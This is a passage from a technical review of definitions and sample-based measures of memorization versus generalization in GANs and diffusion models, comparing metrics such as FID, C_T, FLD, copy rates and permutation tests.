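Liang also bounds the total variation distance, which is 1 for the memorizing model however large the training set. With unlimited generated samples, the expected squared distance is at most the sum of three terms. The first measures how badly the discriminators approximate the log ratio of the target density to the generator's density, for the worst generator in the class. The second measures how far the best generator is from P*, and the third is a sampling error that falls as about 1/√n. The first term is infinite if the class includes generators that can produce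 finite lists of points, so, as with the invertible generators of Bai, Ma and Risteski, the guarantee is useful only when the generator can't memorize.

These rates are for estimating a distribution, while a GAN only has to produce samples from it. Singh and colleagues judge a generator by the distribution of its outputs with the training set held fixed. If someone collected a new training set for every output, the memorizing model's outputs would follow P* exactly. Under this criterion, they show that producing samples is usually no easier statistically than estimating the density, because anyone with a good generator can draw unlimited samples and fit a density to them. GANs therefore can't avoid the curse of dimensionality simply by not writing down a density.

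### Keeping a distance from the training samples

A model that memorizes its training data can satisfy the minimax definition because the definition requires only accuracy. In *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023) therefore also require the model to be far from every distribution concentrated on the training points.

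They obtain this distance by restricting the generator g. Suppose that latent vectors have k coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and that some function h recovers the latent vector from the output, so that h(g(z)) = z. If the slope of h never exceeds L, then

W1(P, Q) ≥ 1/(2L(1 + (2V·n)^(1/k)))

for every distribution Q on the n training points, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. With k = 10, L = 1 and 10,000 training samples, an output is on average at least 0.126 from the nearest training sample.

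In the proof, two outputs within r of the same training point are at most 2r apart, so their latent vectors are at most 2Lr apart. If r is small, the latent vectors whose outputs lie within r of any training point fill only a small part of the latent space, and the rest must produce outputs farther away.

Vardanyan and colleagues also show that if P* itself comes from a smooth generator with such an inverse, and k is greater than 2, the trained model's distance from P* is at most of order n^(−1/k). This rate is the best possible for such targets, and it depends on the number of latent coordinates, not the number of pixels. The training samples are also within order n^(−1/k) of P*, so by the triangle inequality any model that achieves this rate is within the same order of the samples. The trained model is therefore as far from its training samples as its accuracy allows, up to constants.

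The exact memorizing model fails the distance requirement, and the data-blind model fails the accuracy requirement. But the requirements restrict only rates, not constants, so a model can pass even if every output is nearly a copy of a training sample. For example, if a model adds noise to each training sample that is a tenth as large as the typical spacing between samples, its distances from P* and from the samples are both of order n^(−1/k). The explicit bound is stricter, because a generator with such tightly clustered outputs needs an inverse roughly ten times as steep as that of a generator that spreads its outputs evenly.

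The second requirement matters only when a model is no more accurate than its training samples. If the model's error falls faster than the distance between P* and the samples, as Yang and E's criterion requires in high dimensions, the triangle inequality already keeps the model away from the samples. Requiring an inverse can also exclude a perfect model. If P* produces one image over and over, a perfect generator must map many latent vectors to that image, and no function can recover those vectors from it. Vardanyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method poorly approximates low-diversity targets.

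In practice, they train a third network as the inverse and penalize its errors. They tested several penalty strengths on points along a spiral, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The generators became nearly invertible without losing image quality. But copying wasn't a problem even without the penalty, so the experiments could not show whether the penalty reduces it.

### Agreement between models trained on different data

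Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, define generalization without any distance to P*. They train two diffusion models on sets of images that don't overlap, start both from the same noise z, and compare the images x1(z) and x2(z) that come out. Their measure is the cosine similarity

cos(x1, x2) = ⟨x1, x2⟩/(‖x1‖·‖x2‖)

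which is 1 when two images are the same up to overall brightness. The models generalize if they produce nearly the same image from the same noise. In statistical terms, the variance of the trained model, meaning how much it depends on the particular training set, is close to zero.

The main experiment trained two networks, each with 7.6 million parameters, on separate sets of celebrity faces at 80 × 80 pixels. The researchers first removed near-duplicates so that no photograph would appear in both sets. With 1 to 100 images per set, each model reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble images in either set. At that size, each model also removed noise equally well from training and test images.

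A hundred thousand images is only about 16 per pixel, far fewer than the curse of dimensionality would require for an arbitrary distribution. An easier task needed even fewer images. Two smaller networks of a different design, each trained on 20,000 bedroom pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, also produced nearly identical images. From some starting noise, however, the two models trained on 100,000 faces diverged about halfway through generation and produced faces of different people.

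Two models that memorize fail this test because their training sets share no images, but two models that ignore their training data and produce the same grey image from any noise pass it perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores bias, the systematic error that remains when models no longer depend on the particular training set. They treat the visual quality of the faces as evidence of low bias, but not as proof.

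Another of their experiments shows how large the remaining error can be. They shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random order for every image, and trained a network to remove noise from the results. In principle, this is no harder than removing noise from ordinary faces, because a program could first put the pixels back in order. The network nevertheless did much worse on the shuffled faces. Two networks could agree on such data and still both be far from the best solution.

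The test also relies on the fact that, for a diffusion model, P* and the sampling procedure determine which image each starting noise should produce. GANs lack this property, so two GANs that both reproduce P* exactly can map the same latent vector to different images and fail the test. A version for GANs would have to compare their output distributions.

### Agreement that misses the main factor

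Maillard and Goldt asked in 2026 how much such agreement reveals about whether a model has learned P*. They analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. The target is a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction except one, u, where the variance is 1 + β. Here u represents the main latent factor in the data, such as the angle of the lighting in a set of photographs, and β is its signal strength. The model computes the covariance matrix of n samples and multiplies a random vector z by the square root of that matrix to produce an output x(z).

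They define three overlaps, where x1 and x2 now stand for models trained on independent samples:

m = E[max over training samples xi of |cos(xi, x(z))|]

q = E[|cos(x1(z), x2(z))|]

Q = |cos(v1, v2)|

The averages are over z, and v1 and v2 are the directions in which the two models vary most. A high m indicates memorization. The overlap q is the agreement that Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured, and Q shows whether the two models agree on the main factor.

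Memorization disappears first. With one training sample, m is 1, and if d is much larger than n, it falls as √(2·log n/n), which is about 0.30 for 100 samples. Agreement takes longer, because q depends on the ratio n/d. In high dimensions, q is the square of the average of √λ, where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. The overlap Q is zero until n/d reaches 1/β². With γ = n/d, it is then

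Q = (β²γ − 1)/(β(1 + βγ))

For β = 0.5, the threshold is n = 4d.

| n/d | Agreement q | Overlap of main factors Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.94 |

With four samples per dimension, the two models produce very similar outputs, but sampling noise makes their main directions unrelated to each other and to u. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the sample covariance would have variances of up to (1 + √(d/n))², or 2.25 at n = 4d. The true factor has a variance of only 1.5, so spurious directions appear to matter more. Each model's variance along u is still roughly right, but nobody could identify u as the main factor by looking at the model.

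One direction among thousands hardly affects q, so a high q doesn't show whether the models have found that direction. Maillard and Goldt show that q controls the KL divergence per dimension between the model and P*. The total divergence can be large even when q is high. At n = 4d, for example, the divergence is about 0.07 per dimension, which adds up to about 68 in 1,000 dimensions. When the factor is strong enough, Q controls a different distance, the largest difference between the model and P* along any single direction.

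They had to change Q for real photographs because a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance, and even poor models agree on these. Their version, Q*, splits each image into waves, rescales the waves to equal variance, and compares the strongest remaining correlations. On faces from diffusion models, including those Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated, Q* rose sharply as the training set grew.

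They also shifted the waves in each celebrity photograph at random, which destroys the correlations between waves but keeps their strengths. For the simple linear models, Q* then stayed near zero, while q and the original Q didn't change. Agreement can therefore be high even on images that have lost most of their recognizable structure.

Like the test of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, these overlaps between models can indicate generalization even when the models have not learned the target distribution. Two models that ignore the training data and use the same fixed covariance matrix have q = Q = 1 and a low m in high dimensions, whatever the target is. Maillard and Goldt also note that two models can agree because both have dropped the same modes, so models with mode collapse can appear to generalize.

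### Which reference models pass

The entries in the table apply when the target distribution is high-dimensional and has a density, and the training set is large enough for the neural net distance guarantee to hold. The data-blind model always produces the same output, except in the last row, where it has a fixed covariance matrix.

| Definition | Memorizing model | Data-blind model | Perfect model |
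|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap in Jensen–Shannon divergence or W1 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Small gap in neural net distance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Close to the best available model in neural net distance | Passes | Fails, unless the generator can do no better | Passes |
| W2 error with a dimension-free rate | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Best possible rate, discriminator smoothness above d/2 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
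| Best possible rate, discriminator smoothness below d/2, smooth targets | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Best possible rate in W1, plus distance from the samples | Fails | Fails | Passes if an inverse exists |
| Agreement between models trained on different data | Fails | Passes | Passes for diffusion models, can fail for GANs |
| Low m with high q and Q | Fails | Passes | Passes |

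## How can memorization and generalization be measured from samples?

A list of training images scores better than a good GAN on the most common measures of image generators. Measures designed to detect copying do so more reliably, but many also respond to other faults, such as a lack of variety. The most specific methods count near-duplicates of training images among the generated samples and compare this count with the one for held-out images.

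### Scores that the training set wins

In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and scored its outputs, then scored the training images as if a model had generated them. They used two standard scores, the Inception Score and FID, and one of their own, the CNN divergence. The Inception Score is high when an image classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. FID fits one Gaussian to the classifier's features for real images and another to its features for generated images, and measures the distance between the two Gaussians.

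| Score | GAN | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence from training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| CNN divergence from test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The training set easily outscores GAN samples on both standard metrics, the Inception Score and FID, even when FID is computed against test images. FID depends only on the mean and covariance of the image features, and these are almost the same for 50,000 training images as for the target distribution P*.

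A score can penalize memorization only if estimating it takes a large sample from the model. A small batch of outputs rarely contains a repeat, as in the earlier example of 50 outputs from 50,000 memorized photographs, so it could equally have come from a good model. If m outputs are always enough to estimate a score to within ε, a good model and a stored list of m² of its outputs must score within 2ε of each other. For a training set of 50,000 images, a score that needs only about 224 outputs therefore can't distinguish a model that memorized the images from a perfect one.

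A measure also must not require too many samples. The Wasserstein distance needs more samples than any model can generate, and Gulrajani and colleagues note that estimates of it from too few samples systematically favour blurry images.

They also measured how many training images a model has to memorize to beat a GAN trained on small ImageNet pictures. Memorizing 32 images was enough to beat it on the Inception Score and 1,024 on FID, but the CNN divergence required more than a million.

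### A critic trained from scratch

The CNN divergence is a version of the neural net distance. After the generative model has finished training, a new network, the critic, is trained to give high values to held-out images and low values to the model's outputs. The score is the difference between the values for the two groups. The critic trains on about 25 million outputs, so if the model has memorized 50,000 images, each one appears about 500 times, and the critic can learn to recognize it, which raises the score. A critic with a quarter as many channels per layer was worse at detecting memorization, and memorizing 32,768 images was enough to get a lower score than the GAN.

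The critic can also overfit to the held-out images, which are far fewer than the outputs. To see whether this matters, Gulrajani and colleagues scored 64 GANs against 10,000 test images and again against 1.29 million. The smaller test set gave biased scores, but they correlated strongly with the scores from the larger one.

A more serious concern is that the critic resembles a GAN's discriminator, so a GAN trains on almost the same objective that the score measures. This may partly explain why the GAN scored best on CIFAR-10, at 12.97 (lower is better), compared with 14.62 for the training set, 16.17 for an autoregressive model and 18.11 for a variational autoencoder. The score also depends on details of the critic's training, so results from different implementations aren't comparable.

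### Fooling the critic with noise

A generator can get a good score from the critic by adding noise to a few stored images. In *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) built a generator that picks one of a fixed set of handwritten digits at random and adds new noise to every pixel. With strong noise, a generator that stored only 1,000 digits scored much better than all 60,000 training digits without noise. The noisy digits looked worse, but the critic couldn't memorize them because no two were identical.

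The proposed correction is to generate one fixed set of outputs and train the critic only on that set. In a test with 60,000 fixed outputs, more noise made the score worse, as it should. The fixed set has to be larger than the training set to show that a model has more variety than its training set. For real GANs trained on subsets of the digits, the original and corrected procedures gave similar scores, which suggests that GAN outputs contain little noise of this kind.

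Other scores are even easier to fool. Thanh-Tung and Tran show that a model that reproduces just one training image per class gets the highest possible Inception Score if the classifier is perfect. Recall, a popular measure of variety, counts the real images inside balls around the outputs, where each ball is just large enough to reach that output's nearest neighbours among the other outputs. If a model reproduces only the two training images that are farthest apart, each ball reaches the other image and therefore contains the whole training set.

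Thanh-Tung and Tran also propose a score that uses the generator's latent space. As Feiszli observed, a memorizing generator stays near one training sample and then jumps to the next, so its output changes very fast at some point along a path between two latent vectors. The score averages the maximum speed over such paths and adds a distance from the training data. It assumes the data form one connected surface. If P* consists of separate clusters, a perfect generator also has to jump between them. They had not tested how to weight the two parts of the score.

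### Comparing distances to the training set

Meehan and colleagues' test uses three sets of samples: the training set, held-out test samples and generated samples. It measures the distance from each test sample and each generated sample to the nearest training sample. If the model copies, the generated samples tend to be closer to the training samples than the test samples are. The test doesn't require training a new network.

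Suppose the distances are 3, 4 and 5 for three test samples, and 1, 2 and 4.5 for three generated ones. Pairing each test distance with each generated distance gives nine pairs. The generated distance is larger in two of them, where 4.5 is compared with 3 and with 4. For a perfect model, we would expect it to be larger in half of the pairs.

This count of pairs is the Mann–Whitney statistic U. For m generated and n test samples, it becomes a z-score:

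z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A strongly negative z suggests copying, and a strongly positive one suggests underfitting. In the example, z is (2 − 4.5)/2.29 = −1.09. This is weak evidence of copying, because 4 of the 20 possible orderings of three test and three generated distances give a U of 2 or less. If U were the same fraction of its maximum with 30 samples of each kind, z would be −3.7, which would rarely happen by chance.

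Poor samples in one region can hide copying in another, so Meehan and colleagues divide the training data into clusters, compute z in each one, and average the results, weighting each cluster by its share of the test samples. They call this average C_T. In one variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, z was −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another. Positive and negative values can still cancel in C_T, so the individual values matter as well. Small test sets limit the number of clusters. With only 50 test images per ImageNet class, Meehan and colleagues could use only three.

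"A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models" validated C_T on models that place a Gaussian on every training sample. As the Gaussians became narrower than the best width, C_T fell sharply, while FID hardly changed. The paper also tested BigGAN on three ImageNet classes, with latent vectors drawn from a limited range, which gives better but less varied images. C_T stayed well below zero, which indicates copying, until the range was nearly at its maximum.

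### A negative score without copying

A model can get a negative z-score without having seen the training data. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, drew 200 training samples and 200 held-out samples from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Their model used neither set and drew from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.7. Its z-score was −9.8, more extreme than the −3.7 of a model that copied a fifth of its outputs from the training set. The narrower model's outputs concentrate where data are dense, so they lie closer to both training and held-out samples.

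Limiting BigGAN's latent vectors also concentrates its outputs on typical images. Its negative scores may therefore reflect lost variety as well as copying.

### Copying around single training samples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define copying separately around each training sample. Let q(B) and p(B) be the probabilities that the model and P* give to a ball B centred on a training sample. An output in B is a copy if, for chosen constants λ > 1 and γ < 1,

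q(B) ≥ λ·p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

An output counts as a copy only if it lies near a training sample, in a region that is rare under P* and where the model produces outputs at least λ times as often as P* would. The copy rate is the share of outputs that are copies, so poor outputs elsewhere can't offset the copies. The rate is 1 for the memorizing model if P* has a bounded density, and 0 for a perfect model.

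In their two-dimensional example, a comparison over the whole space misses the copies because of the badly fitted outputs. With 2,000 training samples, their method detected copying when copies made up 10% of the output. The test by Meehan and colleagues detected it only at 30%, even after dividing the data into 20 clusters.

Estimating p(B) is the hard part. Bhattacharjee and colleagues set γ to 0.00025, so a ball contains half a training sample on average, which is too few to estimate p(B) by counting. Their algorithm instead counts the samples in a larger ball and scales the result down, assuming that probability grows as r^k, where r is the radius and k is the intrinsic dimension. They prove that detection is impossible without some smoothness condition of this kind. The guarantee also holds only if the number of generated samples grows as n², which means at least billions of samples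 for 50,000 training images.

A model that applies a colour filter to its training images would escape detection, because its outputs are far from the originals in pixel space.

### Leaving out one example

The memorization score of van den Burg and Williams, which measures how much a model depends on a single training example, is

M(i) = log P(xi | all training data) − log P(xi | all training data except xi)

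P is the model's density, averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 10 means that including the example in the training set makes it about 22,000 times as probable.

Training a separate model to leave out each example would be far too slow, so the method divides the data into ten parts and leaves out one part at a time. Ten repetitions require training 100 models and give a score for every example. The method was applied to variational autoencoders.

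In one run on handwritten digits, the training and test losses showed no gap, but leaving one image out of the training set reduced its log-likelihood from about −97, which is typical of its class, to about −178. In another run, high memorization scores appeared before a gap opened between the losses. These results agree with Marion and Wu's view that the classical generalization gap gives little information about what a generative model produces.

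Researchers often show a few outputs beside their nearest training images as evidence that a model hasn't memorized. Van den Burg and Williams point out that shifting a copied image by a few pixels can defeat this check, and that a small selection of outputs can miss the memorized examples. They also compared each training image's distance to the nearest generated image with its distance to the nearest validation image. The ratio of these distances had no strong correlation with their memorization score.

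Their score is related to differential privacy. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With such a method, no example's memorization score can exceed ε. But the score needs a likelihood, so it doesn't apply to GANs, and nobody has established what value counts as high. It can also miss copies of an image that occurs several times in the training data, because removing one occurrence leaves the others.

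### A likelihood built from samples

*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) constructs an approximate likelihood for any generator, including GANs. A pretrained network first converts all images into features. The method then places a Gaussian on each generated sample, as the Parzen window estimate does, but gives each Gaussian its own width. It chooses the widths that make the training images most probable, then measures how probable held-out images are under the resulting mixture.

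Copies lower the likelihood of held-out images because of how the method chooses the Gaussians' widths. If an output lies at distance δ from one training image in a d-dimensional feature space, and its Gaussian has to account only for that image, the best width is δ/√d. As δ goes to zero, the Gaussian becomes a spike that gives almost no probability to held-out images. The final score, FLD, is a rescaled negative log-likelihood that is about 0 for a perfect model and higher for worse ones. A separate measure, FLD on the training images minus FLD on the test images, is negative if the model overfits.

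To compare measures of copying, Jiralerspong and colleagues took outputs from a strong image model and gradually replaced them with training images. They applied the same transformation, such as a blur or a crop, to the outputs and the copies so that image quality stayed roughly constant. Only the FLD gap detected the copying under every transformation. C_T failed on the largest transformations and needed a substantial proportion of copies to detect copying.

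The overall score gives more weight to quality and variety than to novelty. Among six ImageNet models, the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 had both the best FLD, 1.98, and the most negative gap, −0.99. StyleGAN-XL had an FLD of 8.46 and a gap of −0.40. Jiralerspong and colleagues defend this ordering, arguing that a model that sometimes copies is still useful if it also produces new images. Assessing copying therefore requires looking at the gap as well as the score.

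### An audit of the metrics

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models and searched them for copies of training images. They used a calibrated pixel distance, which compares an output's distance to its nearest training image with its distances to other nearby training images. On CIFAR-10, most models produced exact copies. On ImageNet and two other large datasets, they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying.

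They then checked three automatic measures against the copies they had found: the share of outputs that a test called AuthPct classifies as authentic, the share of overly narrow Gaussians in an early version of FLD, and C_T. All three responded in a controlled experiment that moved all samples closer to the training images. Across the CIFAR-10 models, C_T usually moved in the right direction, but the other two failed to separate models that copied more from those that copied less.

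Replacing the training set with test images, which the models could not have memorized, hardly changed C_T or AuthPct. Both measures must therefore depend mainly on something other than memorization. Stein and colleagues suspect that C_T is affected by a loss of variety and AuthPct by image quality, and the narrow Gaussian of Majhi and Bagchi shows how a loss of variety can affect C_T. The audit did not test the gap between training and test FLD.

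Stein and colleagues recommend searching directly for copies with the calibrated distance, although this is laborious and needs tuning. To measure image quality, they recommend replacing the classifier in FID with DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels. The more than 1,000 people who judged images in their study found those from diffusion models more realistic than FID suggested.

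### Swapping the labels

Majhi and Bagchi use the idea of exchanging training and held-out images to build an exact test. They combine the two sets, relabel the images at random as training or held-out, and recompute the chosen statistic. If the model has not memorized anything and the original split was random, the real labels should look like any other labelling. With B relabellings, of which b give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

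(1 + b)/(1 + B)

For the narrow Gaussian model that scored −9.8, this p-value is 0.91. Its outputs are close to all the data, so swapping the labels makes no difference.

Several statistics were tested on 29 generators trained on CIFAR-10 images, including diffusion models, autoencoders and GANs. Four generators copied training images in at least a fifth of their outputs, 24 copied almost nothing, and one borderline case was set aside. Every statistic detected the four. Of the other 24, the usual z-score wrongly flagged ten as copying. With the swap test, the z-score still flagged five, and the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image flagged seven. These seven models depended on their training images but didn't reproduce them.

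A narrower statistic, which counts the outputs very close to a training image and subtracts the number equally close to a held-out image, flagged none. "Very close" means within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. It also detected ten copies among 500 outputs in every trial, whereas the nearest-image statistic did so only when there were fifty. This perfect record is weaker evidence of its accuracy because Majhi and Bagchi used the same distance threshold to decide which outputs were copies.

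A recommended variant draws balls around the outputs and the training images, then counts the separate regions where the two kinds of ball overlap to estimate how many different training images a model has copied. For a diffusion model trained on 200 images, 401 of 500 outputs were copies. These came from 128 different training images, and the estimate was 116.

### What each method needs and misses

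| Method | Retraining the generative model | Held-out data | Feature space or distance | Likelihood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | No | Optional | Feature space | No | Rewards memorization |
| CNN divergence | No, but trains a critic | Yes | No | No | Misses noisy copies of a small subset |
| C_T | No | Yes | Distance | No | Confuses low variety with copying |
| Copy rate | No | No | Distance | No | Misses transformed copies |
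| Leave-one-out score | Yes, many times | No | No | Yes | Can miss copies of duplicated images |
| FLD | No | Yes | Feature space | No | Can rank a model that overfits first |
| Calibrated distance search | No | No | Distance | No | Can miss rare or transformed copies |
| Swap test with near-duplicate count | No | Yes, from a random split | Distance | No | Misses transformed copies |

The swap test has the firmest statistical basis when a GAN's developers have kept a random held-out set. It can use any distance, but with a pixel distance it still misses shifted or recoloured copies.

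### Current practice

Researchers still use the z-score underlying C_T, with precautions. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use it to study models that generate three-dimensional shapes. They compare z-scores only between models of similar quality, since a high score can mean either new shapes or bad ones. They also compare seven distances with human judgements and choose the one that most often finds the training shape a model has copied.

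The choice of distance can reverse the conclusion about whether a model has memorized its training samples. For one model, Pu and colleagues obtained z-scores of 15.7 and 2.5 with two image networks, but −5.6 with the distance they had validated. Scores from different datasets are also hard to compare. The model Wavelet Generation scored −1.35 on chairs and produced near-replicas, while the largest version of the model Trellis scored −2.19 on a much larger dataset and still seemed to generalize reasonably well.

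Medical researchers often rely on SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) selects models using FID and SSCD, and treats a similarity above 0.85 as possible memorization. It checks 50 images for each model and setting, so if 1% of a model's outputs were copies, the sample would contain none about 61% of the time. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) says that SSCD was trained on generic images and may miss fine medical detail. For MRI scans, *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports that FID and MMD improve as the share of duplicates rises, and that the starting value of C_T varies widely between datasets. It proposes a score with a more consistent scale that also identifies individual leaked images.

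*Carré du champ flow matching* and *Generation Properties of Stochastic Interpolation under Finite Training Set* (2025) also use the ratio of nearest to second-nearest distance, for which Bonnaire and colleagues set a threshold of one third. If data are spread evenly around an output, the ratio falls below one third by chance with probability (1/3)^k, where k is the intrinsic dimension. This probability is 11% in two dimensions and about one in a million at the estimated dimension of handwritten digits. The ratio fails to detect a copy of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest distances are equal.

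To summarize a whole model, researchers often report the share of outputs whose similarity to the training set passes a threshold, or the 95th percentile of that similarity. The percentile can miss copies that make up less than 5% of the output. *SolidMark* (2025) notes that neither near-identical copying nor the looser reproduction of an image's content has a precise mathematical definition. *PALATE* (2025) describes FLD as the only efficient metric that combines quality, variety and memorization, but finds that it requires a lot of computation on large, complex datasets, and proposes an alternative.

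Thresholds can also distort judgements about whether a remedy works. Majhi and Bagchi re-examined MemBench, a benchmark of training images that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion reproduces. They compared these images with similar ones that the model had not memorized, and kept the expected share of false detections at 5%. MemBench's remedies roughly halve memorization by the benchmark's own threshold. But in Majhi and Bagchi's test, random changes to the prompt made two thirds of the detected images undetectable, and the most effective remedy made all of them undetectable.
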